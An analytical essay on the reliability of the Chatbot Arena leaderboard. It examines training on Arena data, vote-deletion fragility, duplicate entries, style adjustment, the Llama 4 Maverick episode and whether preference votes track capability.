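Singh and colleagues tested whether Arena data makes a model better at answering the kind of prompt found on Arena. They trained three versions of a seven-billion-parameter model, the base for some of Cohere's Command models, on mixes containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. The rest of each mix came from Cohere's own collection of instruction-following, multilingual, mathematics and coding examples. Each version trained for about 1,300 steps of 128 examples, so the 30% mix supplied roughly 50,000 Arena examples and the 70% mix about 116,000.

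The researchers then compared each version with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on ArenaHard, which consists of 500 difficult English prompts from Arena users. GPT-4o judged the answers. The researchers also tested the three versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The third column below converts the win rates into Arena points.

| Arena data in the mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Equivalent gap to Llama | MMLU score |
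|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | −205 | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | −51 | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | −1 | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues describe the improvement as a relative gain of 112%, so the win rate slightly more than doubled. About three-quarters of the improvement came from the first 30% of Arena data.

They regard the result as a lower bound because they did not try to find the best mix or settings. That is reasonable for this small model, but a company with plenty of good chat data might gain much less. The experiment also can't show how much of the gain is specific to Arena. Real conversations from another website might have helped too, and some of the Arena answers may have come from much stronger models, which the small one could learn to imitate. A fourth version trained on conversations from elsewhere, with answers of similar quality, would separate these effects.

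LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a static test of 500 prompts with an AI judge and no human votes, so the experiment doesn't support a 112% gain on the real site. Singh and colleagues had cited a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and Arena's ranking. But a test that ranks very different models correctly can still overstate the improvement in a model trained for that kind of test. LMArena is right that the size of the gain with human voters is unknown, but the experiment is still good evidence that a small model learns something useful about Arena prompts from Arena data.

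The two sides could have settled this by entering the three versions in Arena. With 1,000 battles for each version, the margin of error on the gap between two versions would be about 30 points, so the test could detect the 50-point gap that the AI judge's choices imply between the 30% and 70% mixes.

The MMLU scores are weaker evidence of overfitting than Singh and colleagues suggest. The score fell by 2.1 percentage points with 30% Arena data but by only 0.6 with 70%, and each mix had a single training run. MMLU also depends heavily on knowledge a model acquires before this stage of training. The scores are not evidence that Arena data made the model more knowledgeable, but they also don't show that the extra skill was useful only in Arena.

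### Learning the questions or learning the task

A developer could benefit from old prompts because users ask them again. In Cohere's sample, removing duplicates eliminated 20.1% of prompts on average and 26.5% in March 2025. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-duplicates.

In its 2025 post, LMArena said that about 70% of prompts each month are fresh, so developers can't prepare a model for them. This is largely consistent with Cohere's figures, because about 30% of prompts are still not fresh.

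A rough calculation suggests that repeated prompts alone give a fairly small advantage. Suppose 9% of battles use a prompt from the previous month, and a developer that has seen all those prompts raises its model's win rate on them from 50% to 70%. The model's overall win rate would then rise by 1.8 percentage points, or about 12 Arena points. A developer that saw only a fifth of the prompts might gain 2 or 3 points, and Arena's filter for the most repeated prompts should reduce the benefit further.

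Knowing what kinds of questions people ask is probably more useful. Singh and colleagues mention a public sample of 33,000 Arena conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer. A developer can use such patterns without training on any Arena conversations, for example by changing how much mathematics or fiction is in the training data, or by having a model write new examples in the same style.

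*How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (Dominguez-Olmedo, 2025) calls this "training on the test task", as distinct from training on the test questions themselves. If Arena measures what people prefer, learning what they prefer is a legitimate way to do better. Dominguez-Olmedo thinks the unfairness comes from unequal access, and proposes that Arena release all its data. He argues that if Arena only limited how much new data each company can collect, companies that had already collected data would keep their advantage, and rich companies could still buy preference data elsewhere.

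Releasing all the data would largely break the loop, because a leading model's battles would help its rivals as much as its developer. But it would also make it easier to train on repeated questions, which LMSYS gave as its reason for releasing only a fifth of the data. Arena now also has a commercial reason to withhold data, because it sells samples of its feedback.

### Tests with human voters

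*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) is the closest test of the loop with human voters. Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and the chatbots then competed in a small blind arena. Each agent received the records of its chatbot's 213 to 276 battles, including the votes and the unnamed rivals' answers, and had three more days to improve the chatbot before a second round of voting.

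The researchers scored the chatbots with a Bradley-Terry model that adjusts for length and formatting. Their reference was NVIDIA's own version of the same base model, which didn't change between the two rounds. Eight of the ten chatbots improved relative to it, and the median gain across all ten was 28 points.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The first round's scores were based on about 145 votes per model and the second round's on about 200, so each score had a margin of error of roughly 40 to 60 points. All ten comparisons also depend on the same reference model, NVIDIA's. If it scored somewhat too high by chance in the first round, all ten chatbots would seem to have improved in the second.

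The largest gain was probably too big to be due to chance. A chatbot trained by the agent DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 207 points behind the reference to 35 behind, while its median answer grew from 61 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 508. In the first round, the longer answer had won 72% of the votes that weren't ties. Another chatbot gained 98 points with almost no change in length, although one agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes. The agents also used the battles to find incomplete answers, repetition and unnecessary refusals.

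Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of the feedback, because the agents also had more time and computing power. A control group with the same resources but no battle records would have isolated it. All the agents also received similar numbers of battles, so the experiment can't show whether more exposure leads to a larger gain.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar cycle outside arenas, in which Meta repeatedly retrained the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In week-long tests on randomly chosen groups of users, seven of eight new versions increased engagement, and the best raised a measure of engagement depth by 19.4%. The team changed its training methods as well as its data, and engagement isn't the same as winning a blind comparison.

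Meta's users produced far more conversations than the team could train on, so the team kept only a selection and capped any one character's share at 3%. It relied mainly on trained annotators' judgements because signals from ordinary users were noisy. A company in this position is unlikely to gain much from a few thousand extra Arena prompts, although comparisons with rivals' models may still be valuable. A small developer with no popular chatbot has more to gain from Arena data.

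### How strong the loop would have to be

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives a simple model of how a company's useful data $D$ changes with the amount of use $Q$ that its models get:

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \eta Q - \mu D$$

Here $\eta$ is the amount of useful training data per unit of use, and $\mu$ is the rate at which old data loses its value as people's questions change. If use $Q$ stays constant, the stock of data settles at $\eta Q/\mu$. A company with twice the use ends up with twice the data, and its lead in data grows only if the data brings it more use. The market either settles with several companies or ends with one winner, depending on how strong that feedback is.

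The same reasoning applies to arenas. If data loses half its value every six months, the data from extra battles at launch is worth only a quarter as much a year later, so a company needs continued extra exposure to keep its advantage.

A lucky lead also has to bring in enough data to reproduce itself in the next model. Suppose a lead of $L$ points multiplies a company's Arena data by $m$, and each doubling of that data adds $g$ points to its next model. If rivals' data stays the same, the next model inherits the whole lead only if

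$$g \log_2 m \ge L$$

If a company has one model in Arena, a 10-point lead that doubles the model's exposure also doubles the company's data, and $g$ would have to be at least 10 for the next model to inherit the whole lead. If the company has five equally exposed models and the lead doubles the exposure of only one, its data grows by 20%, and $g$ would have to be about 38. With $g = 10$, its next model would inherit less than 3 of the 10 points.

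In Singh and colleagues' experiment, raising the share of Arena data from 30% to 70% added about 41 points per doubling. That would be enough in both cases, but the experiment used an AI judge and a small, lightly trained model. The figure for a leading model is probably much lower, because its developer has already trained it on large amounts of preference data. The loop therefore seems most plausible for a small company with a single successful model, and least plausible for the large companies now at the top.

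### From early exposure to a successor's score

No public study seems to trace how one model's early exposure affects its successor's score. Such a study would need monthly records of the prompts and votes each company received and of what it used in training. It would also need a stable standard for comparing the old model with the new one, because a company whose models improve as fast as everyone else's will appear not to improve in the ranking. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes that many models in Arena are fixed versions that the public judges over many months. A researcher could compare the old model and its successor against these fixed versions.

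Records alone wouldn't be enough, because companies with good research teams tend to have both more exposure and better successor models. One solution is to compare models just above and just below a cut-off for extra exposure, such as the top-ten rule that Singh and colleagues described. Their scores would be nearly equal, but their exposure would differ. However, if the successors' improvements have a standard deviation of 30 points, detecting a 20-point effect would take about 35 models on each side, and detecting a 5-point effect would take more than 500.

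An experiment within one company would need far fewer models. The company could train two otherwise identical versions of its next model, one on all its Arena data and the other on a random half, and enter both in Arena. After 10,000 battles each, the margin of error on the gap between their scores would be about 10 points. Repeating this at several companies would show how many points a model gains with real voters when its Arena data doubles. Together with Arena's records of how much extra exposure a high rank brings, these results would show whether a lucky lead can sustain itself.

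## Repeatability: whether the same models would finish in the same order again

The third premise is that an arena's final order depends on early luck. Arena has no equivalent of MusicLab's eight worlds to measure that luck.

Researchers can approximate a rerun in three ways. They can enter the same model twice under different names and compare the scores. They can redraw votes at random from the record many times, refit the ranking each time and count how often the order changes. They can also delete votes and see how few deletions change the order.

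Redrawing and deleting votes both start from the battles that actually took place, so neither can show what would have happened if early votes had gone differently and the site had then shown other models more often. Duplicate entries of the same model can show this, at least in principle, because each copy gets its own early votes and later exposure.

### Two copies of one model

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues entered two copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the site that the copies were identical. The team entered only two to avoid using up too many volunteers' votes. The copies finished 17 points and several places apart, and the team concluded that a company could gain places just by submitting the same model more than once.

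LMArena replied that the copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was within "the expected statistical noise". It quoted slightly different scores, 15 points apart.

Both sides are right. With so few votes, two identical copies would end up at least 17 points apart about 27% of the time, and their average gap would be about 12 points, so the result is ordinary noise. But that much noise can move a model past several others when scores are close. In Arena's mid-November 2026 table, the models in sixth and 22nd place were also 17 points apart.

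LMArena also wrote that there was "no evidence that rankings would differ". That is true if it means that neither copy was shown to be better. But Arena now gives every model its own rank by score, and under that rule the two copies would be five places apart.

A longer version of this test would address premise 3 directly. Suppose Arena entered 50 pairs of identical copies and kept them all on the site. The average gap within a pair should be about 12 points after 1,000 battles per copy and about 4 after 10,000. If the gaps stayed near 12, a lucky early lead would be helping a copy stay ahead.

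### Deleting a handful of votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change first place. They estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and refitted the scores. The refit confirms that every reported change is real, but the method can miss a smaller set of votes that would also change first place.

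In a set of 57,477 Arena votes from the GPT-4 era, deleting two votes (0.003%) moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In those two battles, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Deleting three votes changed which models were in the top five.

Losses like these matter more than others because the Bradley-Terry fit responds to surprise. If a model loses a battle that it had a chance $p$ of winning, deleting that battle raises its score by roughly

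$$\Delta \approx \frac{400}{\ln 10} \times \frac{p}{\sum_t p_t(1-p_t)}$$

where the sum covers all the model's battles and the opponents' scores stay fixed. Take a model with 5,000 battles in which $p_t(1-p_t)$ averages 0.2. Deleting a loss to an equal opponent raises its score by 0.09 points, and deleting a loss in a battle it should have won 95% of the time raises it by 0.17.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) repeated the vote-deletion test and also tried reversing votes. The table shows how many votes each team had to delete or reverse to replace the leader.

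| Votes | Total | Deletions, Huang and colleagues | Deletions, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |

The two teams may have handled ties differently, or the later search may have missed some smaller sets. The figure of 179 looks especially doubtful because reversing one vote has about the same effect as deleting two, so 12 reversals should correspond to roughly 24 deletions.

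MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, was by far the hardest of the language-model rankings to change. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because of its expert judges and carefully designed questions. A simpler explanation is that it compares only six models, so its leader may have been further ahead. Huang and colleagues themselves found that rankings are more fragile when the scores are closer.

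### Chosen votes and chance

These studies measure the worst case rather than the effect of chance, because the researchers picked the most damaging votes out of tens of thousands. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed 30 randomly chosen Chatbot Arena votes, the order of the 64 models hardly moved. Reversing 30 carefully chosen votes changed the order of about 15 of the 2,016 possible pairs of models.

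It still matters that first place can change so easily, because it shows how close the top two models were. In the example above, deleting two surprising losses raises a model's score by about a third of a point, while the standard error of that score is 5.5 points. If two votes can reverse a lead, the two models would be about equally likely to finish ahead in a full rerun.

The share of votes that must be deleted to erase a lead is a poor guide to how secure the lead is. Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text ranking by 7 points in late November 2026. Deleting one of its wins over a close rival would lower its score by about 0.08 points, so erasing the lead would take roughly 90 deletions, or 0.001% of the site's 9.2 million votes. That is a smaller share than in the GPT-4 example, even though Gemini's lead is much safer, because most of the 9.2 million votes come from battles that involve neither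 of the top two models.

Confidence intervals offer only limited protection against deliberately chosen deletions. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also found that putting a lower-ranked model's whole interval above that of the model just ahead took, on average, 13 times as many changes as swapping their scores. For the models in 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, two deletions swapped the scores, and 19 made the lower model look clearly better. The test used approximate intervals, but even exact ones would account only for random variation, not for selective deletions.

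Arena's filter for repeated prompts removes far more votes than these studies did. Even if those votes were a random tenth of the total, removing them would typically shift the score of a model with 5,000 battles by almost 2 points. The order of two closely ranked models can therefore depend on a reasonable choice about which votes to count.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also deleted one model and all its battles from the Chatbot Arena data. This removed 6.2% of the votes and moved 28 of the other models, one of them by ten places, but only about 1.5% of pairs changed order. They treat the deletion as simulating a model's retirement, but Arena keeps retired models' votes, so it is closer to a history in which the model never entered.

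### How many votes it takes

Whether a rerun would give the same order depends mainly on the size of the gap and the number of votes. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, applies a standard formula to direct battles between two models. If the better model wins a share $½ + \delta$ of the battles that don't end in ties, the number of such battles needed is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 1.28)^2}{4\delta^2} \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

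This gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference with a test at the 5% level. Statisticians call that chance the test's power. Converting Arena points into win rates gives these requirements:

| True gap in Arena points | Better model's win rate | Direct battles needed, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% | about 320,000 |
| 7 | 51.0% | about 26,000 |
| 10 | 51.4% | about 12,700 |
| 20 | 52.9% | about 3,200 |
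| 50 | 57.1% | about 520 |
| 100 | 64.0% | about 130 |

About 9,000 battles would shrink the margin of error to 7 points, but the test would still miss a 7-point gap half the time. Detecting that gap reliably requires nearly three times as many battles.

Lee examined 34 pairs of Arena models, each with at least 200 decisive votes. In six pairs, the better model's win rate was within 10 percentage points of an even split, and a typical pair in that group would need about 500 votes to show which model was better. Six pairs are too few to say how common close contests are. The threshold also counts fairly large gaps as close, since a 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 70 Arena points, far more than the current gap between first and tenth place.

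Changing how votes are divided among types of prompt may not make the ranking much more repeatable. Lee proves that if every type is about equally informative, no division does much better than following the types' natural proportions. Choosing prompts that separate models more clearly can help. For the same pairs of models, results varied about a third less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench than on Arena. But a ranking based on such prompts would no longer reflect whatever users happen to ask.

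Lee also reports that when each pair had 50 early votes, the early margins had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the final ones. This suggests that early results are usually a good guide to final results, but it is weak evidence against premise 3. The final margins may include the early votes, and many of the pairs were far apart, so the correlation could be high even if many closely matched models changed order.

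### Which differences would survive

The published margins give a rough idea of what a rerun of the November 2026 ranking would look like. Suppose Arena collected the same number of new votes for each model from the same kind of users. If two models are $d$ points apart and have margins $m_1$ and $m_2$, the chance that the same one comes out ahead is about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96\,d}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{m_1^2+m_2^2}}\right)$$

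where $\Phi$ gives the area under a standard bell curve up to that value. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both the original scores and the new ones contain errors. The table uses the scores that IT之家 published for 16 to 22 November.

| Places compared | Gap | Chance of the same order in a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 7 | 81% |
| 1st and 5th | 21 | 99% |
| 1st and 10th | 26 | over 99.9% |
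| 3rd and 4th | 2 | 60% |
| 4th and 10th | 10 | 97% |
| 5th and 10th | 5 | 83% |
| 7th and 10th | 2 | 61% |

Gemini 4 Carbon would keep first place about 78% of the time, since the third-placed model could also overtake it. These figures slightly overstate the leader's chances, because its score probably includes some good luck.

The order of the models in seventh to tenth place means very little, because all four were within 2 points of each other. IT之家's table had Claude Fable 5.2 seventh and Claude Opus 4.6 eighth, but Arena's own page for 22 November had them the other way round. Settling a 2-point gap through direct battles would take almost four times as many votes as Opus 4.6 has received against all opponents.

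Further down the ranking, a small change in score can look like a real decline. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 24th with 1485 points in IT之家's table for 9 to 15 November and 29th with 1482 a week later. New models entering above it accounted for three of the five lost places. The following week it gained one point and rose to 27th, which IT之家 described as the clearest rise among Chinese models on the text leaderboard. In mid-November, Arena's own rank spread for the model ran from 9 to 50.

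Each weekly table includes most of the votes behind the previous one, so comparing them doesn't show whether a fresh set of votes would produce the same order. Carbon scored 1526 in mid-November and 1527 a week later, and its vote count was nearly the same, at 4,273 in one table and 4,262 in the other. The second score therefore adds almost no new evidence that Carbon deserves first place.

A study described by the University of Michigan found that Bradley-Terry rankings were accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons, and warned that a new model could look stronger than it is. It recommended Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, as more consistent when comparison counts are uneven. The warning is reasonable for anyone who reads the ranks without the margins.

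A rerun with a different audience could change more than these figures suggest. Margins of error treat votes as independent, but an arena's users may share tastes that another group of users wouldn't have. Lee gives the variance of a win rate when votes have a small correlation $\rho$ with one another:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one vote. As $n$ grows, this approaches $\sigma^2\rho$ instead of zero. If $\rho$ were only 0.001, a standard error of about 11 Arena points would remain however many people voted. Lee found practically no correlation among votes on the same prompt, but that doesn't rule out tastes shared across a whole audience. One arena can't reveal them, because they affect all its votes.

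### Running several arenas at once

Nobody seems to have run the arena equivalent of MusicLab. It would need a set of models that don't change, and users whom the site assigns at random to one of several separate arenas. Suppose there are 20 models and 24 arenas, all starting with no votes. For the first 1,000 battles per model, every arena draws models equally. The arenas then follow one of three rules, with eight arenas for each:

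- Equal sampling: every model keeps appearing equally often.
- Early leaders: the five models with the highest scores appear three times as often as the others.
- Random favourites: five models picked by lot appear three times as often as the others.

The random favourites are necessary because models with fewer battles have noisier scores, so uneven exposure makes scores less repeatable even if early luck has no lasting effect. Comparing the early-leader arenas only with the equal ones would count some of that noise as cumulative advantage.

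MusicLab's measure of unpredictability can be applied to arenas by replacing market shares with Arena scores. It is then the average difference between a model's scores in two arenas that follow the same rule. Each arena's scores should first be shifted to have the same average, since the zero point is arbitrary. Using each model's share of votes instead would be a mistake, because the rules determine that share.

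Suppose each equal-sampling arena should be able to detect a 20-point gap between two models with 90% power. Lee's formula requires $2.63/0.0288^2$, or about 3,200 direct battles. If the models mostly face other opponents, both scores contribute error and each model needs about twice as many battles, or 6,400. Each battle involves two models, so one arena needs

$$\frac{20 \times 6{,}400}{2} = 64{,}000 \text{ votes}$$

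and 24 arenas need about 1.5 million. If a quarter of battles end in ties, the total is about 2 million, or a little over a fifth of the votes in Arena's text ranking. Detecting a 10-point gap would take four times as many.

With 6,400 battles per model, chance alone should produce an unpredictability of about 4.9 points under equal sampling, and about 5.4 points with random favourites and the same total number of battles. Eight arenas per rule would probably be enough to detect a further increase of 1.5 points in the early-leader arenas. A smaller increase could go unnoticed, but it would rarely matter except between models with close scores.

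A second calculation would test premise 3 more directly. A model's early luck in one arena is its score after 1,000 battles minus its average final score across all the arenas. The researchers could measure how much of that luck remains at the end. Under equal sampling, the first 1,000 battles are about 16% of the total, so about 16% of the early luck should remain. With eight arenas of 20 models each, the researchers could measure this share to within about 6 percentage points. If nearly all the early luck remained in the early-leader arenas, premise 3 would be true in the strong sense that MusicLab suggests. More likely, lucky starts would fade faster than unlucky ones, because the lucky models get more of the later battles.

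Because the models don't change, this design leaves out what developers learn from battles. In a further group of arenas, a separate team could retrain each model using only the votes from its own arena. Each original model would then have several successors, and the researchers could check whether the strongest ones came from the versions that were luckiest early on.

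## Capability: what a preference vote does and does not show

Premise 4, that the ranking doesn't track capability, could be true even if exposure had no effect, because votes measure which answers people prefer.

MusicLab avoided this problem because it measured a song's quality by listeners' independent choices, and nobody could show that those choices were wrong. Arena voters can prefer an answer that is wrong, such as an incorrect drug dose or a sorting program that crashes. For prompts like these, correctness is a better standard than votes, but there is probably no better standard than votes for a poem or a film recommendation.

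### Voters and experts

For its 2024 paper, LMSYS randomly selected 160 battles in which GPT-4-Turbo faced a much weaker model, either Llama-2-13b or GPT-3.5-Turbo. UC Berkeley graduate students, serving as experts, judged the answers blind, checking facts with a search engine and spending three to five minutes on each battle. Users agreed with the experts 73% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. LMSYS concluded that the votes were of decent quality, and attributed most of the gap between the two rates to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

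These percentages are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles whoever judged them. Two people who each pick it 85% of the time will agree on about 75% of battles even if their choices are otherwise unrelated. The last column below shows the agreement expected in this way from GPT-4-Turbo's win rate under each judge, ignoring ties.

| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Judges compared | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
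|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | Users and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% |
| Llama-2-13b | Users and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% |
| Llama-2-13b | The two experts | 89.8% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Users and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Users and expert 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | The two experts | 79.4% | 75.6% |

In the first row, users and the expert agreed no more often than they would by chance. A single vote is therefore weak evidence of which answer an expert would prefer.

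The overall results are more reassuring. Users' votes put GPT-4-Turbo about 250 Arena points ahead of Llama-2-13b, and the experts' choices put it about 350 ahead. Its leads over GPT-3.5-Turbo were about 200 and 315 points. Careful checking widened both gaps. Voters who miss errors at random pull win rates towards 50%, which shrinks a strong model's lead without changing the order. The order changes only if voters' mistakes favour particular models.

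*Style Over Substance* (2025) suggests that such mistakes do have a direction. Judges in that study rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. When the researchers asked for separate ratings of several qualities instead of one overall verdict, AI judges became considerably better at assessing factual accuracy, but the crowd's judgements didn't improve significantly. A likely reason is that people who don't check facts can't rate accuracy well, even when asked about it separately.

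Arena could directly measure and publish how often voters choose the correct answer, using battles where the prompt has a checkable answer and exactly one model got it right.

### Adjusting for style

If voters reward length and formatting for their own sake, Arena can estimate that effect and subtract it. LMSYS (2024) introduced such an adjustment in August 2024. It adds style to the Bradley-Terry calculation almost as if it were another competitor, so that a difference in length has a score of its own. The first version covered an answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. In simplified form:

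$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = \xi_A - \xi_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4}\beta_k\,(x_{A,k} - x_{B,k})$$

Here $x_{A,k}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in A's answer, and $\beta_k$ is how strongly voters favour that feature. The fit can separate a model's strength from its style because the same model writes longer answers in some battles than in others. If its longer answers win more often against similar opponents, the estimated $\beta$ for length is positive.

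As a hypothetical example, suppose that writing twice as much as the opponent adds 20 points to a model's rating. A model that usually does this, but is otherwise no better than its rivals, would lead them by about 20 points before the adjustment for length and roughly tie with them after it.

In 2024, the adjustment moved two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, below most of the leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

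But the fit can't show whether longer answers win because voters like length or because those answers contain more useful information. If thorough answers are both longer and better, the adjustment also removes credit for being thorough. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later extension with the same problem. The extension added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, on a scale from very negative to very positive. LMArena acknowledged that a positive tone and a good answer may go together.

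In August 2025 Arena found that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and it made the plain Bradley-Terry model the default for its search ranking. Companies also control for different features. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival preference ranking that adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting.

An experiment would show the effect of formatting more clearly than any of these adjustments. Arena could reformat one answer in a random share of battles, leaving the words unchanged, and compare the win rates. Arena would still have to decide how to treat flattery, jokes and confidently stated mistakes, which a count of headers can't detect.

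### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Its launch announcement, quoted by a reader of Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, advertised an arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which ranked second. Malik (2025), in *Meta Fudging Facts Again. This time about AI*, pointed out that Meta had optimised this version for conversation and that it was not the model the public could download.

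In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to add the released version and changed its policy. In Mowshowitz's newsletter, one reader said the answers users had voted for seemed "absurdly obnoxious and bad".

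By 12 April, the released version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder (2025). Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model* placed it behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder cautioned that the differences between models were often marginal, so a few places may mean little. The experimental version could also have benefited from luck in the choice among the 27 private variants that Singh and colleagues counted. But neither marginal differences nor lucky selection is likely to explain why the released version ranked 30 places lower.

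The episode is good evidence that a developer can gain many places by training a model to win votes. It is weaker evidence that the votes ignored capability, because the experimental version may also have been better at some tasks. Meta could settle this by publishing both versions' results on the same task benchmarks. If the two versions scored about equally, the difference in rank would come almost entirely from how the answers were written.

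### One model in several rankings

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents Fable 5.2 as a model for "the most daunting technical challenges". Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) reported that the model had set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks it first of 74 models on a separate index, with 65 points against a median of 40.

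Fable 5.2 entered Arena's text ranking in seventh place, 24 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which held the previous record of 169 on Epoch's index, had been in the text ranking since September but was outside the top ten.

Arena's rankings also disagree with one another. The table uses IT之家's figures for text and web development in the week of 16 to 22 November 2026. The last column, for models working as agents, comes from 杨 (2026), *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*.

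| Model | Text | Web development | Agent Arena Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1st | 4th | 4th |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2nd | outside the top ten | 11th |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3rd | 6th | 2nd |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7th | 1st | 1st |

The web development ranking also comes from blind votes, so the disagreement isn't simply between voters and benchmarks. The scores imply that users would prefer Carbon to Fable 5.2 in 53.4% of chat comparisons, but Fable 5.2 to Carbon in 57.8% of web development comparisons. Both gaps are larger than their margins of error, though Fable 5.2 ran at slightly different settings in the two rankings. The web development ranking also separates the models more, with 81 points between first and tenth place, compared with 26 in text. This may be because voters can try out a web page and notice when it doesn't work.

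A very capable model has fewer chances to stand out in ordinary chat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judged that Fable 5.2 was not much better than Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes. He recommended Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks, but still preferred Opus 5.5 for editing. He noted that Opus 5.5 kept its lead on two tests in which a judge rates a finished piece of work.

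When Arena introduced a category for expert-level prompts in November 2025, only 5.5% of prompts qualified. Suppose a model wins 80% of its battles on those prompts, a lead of about 240 points, and half of its battles on the rest. Its overall win rate is

$$0.055 \times 0.8 + 0.945 \times 0.5 \approx 0.517$$

which is a lead of less than 12 points. If users like its style slightly less and it wins only 48% of the ordinary battles, the overall rate falls to 49.8%. A small disadvantage in style would then cancel a very large advantage on hard questions.

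Voters may also penalize a model for answering slowly. Artificial Analysis measured a wait of almost four minutes before Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, began to answer. Simple chat questions may take far less time, but none of the style features that LMSYS first listed would correct for any such penalty.

Votes and benchmarks sometimes agree on the leader. In June 2026, Doroshenko reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place in both Arena's text ranking, with 1510 points, and FrontierSWE, a software engineering test.

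### What a correlation can show

Researchers often defend a ranking by showing that it correlates with others, but the correlation is little evidence that the preferred answers are correct if both rankings measure preferences. Arena closely matches ArenaHard, for example, which measures an AI judge's preferences.

Even a high correlation with a benchmark of checkable tasks might not apply to the leaders, because their scores are so close. Suppose the correlation is $r$ across all models, and the leaders' arena scores are only $u$ times as spread out as everyone's. If the benchmark scores scatter equally around the trend everywhere, the correlation among the leaders is

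$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

With $r = 0.9$ and $u = 0.2$, this is about 0.38. The arena ranking would then be poor for choosing among the best models, even though it would distinguish strong models from weak ones very well.

Seven models appear in both the text and the web development tables that IT之家 published for mid-November. The rank correlation between their positions is 0.54, and it is positive only because four models from Google and Anthropic are ahead of three Chinese ones in both tables. Among the four, the correlation is −0.8, and among the three it is −1. These groups are too small, and some of the scores too close, to conclude that the two rankings really run in opposite directions within each group.

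A correlation also doesn't show what causes it. Newer models tend to be better at tasks and more pleasant to talk to, because developers work on both. A ranking based on politeness alone might therefore correlate fairly well with one based on mathematical ability.

Premise 4 is therefore too strong. Large gaps in Arena scores probably reflect capability, as the experts' judgements of GPT-4-Turbo suggest. But the text ranking is a poor guide to which of the leading models can do the hardest work. The main reason seems to be what people ask and what they like in an answer, rather than exposure.

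### From votes to behaviour

On 4 June 2026, Arena launched Agent Arena, a ranking based on what happens when people give models work to do. Users hand a task, such as writing code or doing research, to an agent that can run commands and search the web. According to Arena, the site picks the model at random and records five signals:

- whether the user marks the task as a success;
- whether the user's messages contain more praise than complaints;
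- whether the agent fixes its mistakes when the user corrects it;
- how quickly it recovers from a failed command;
- whether it tries to use a tool that doesn't exist.

For each signal, Arena estimates how much better a model does than the average of all the models. If $Y$ is the outcome of a session and there are $M$ models, the effect of model $m$ is

$$\tau_m = E[Y \mid m] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}E[Y \mid j]$$

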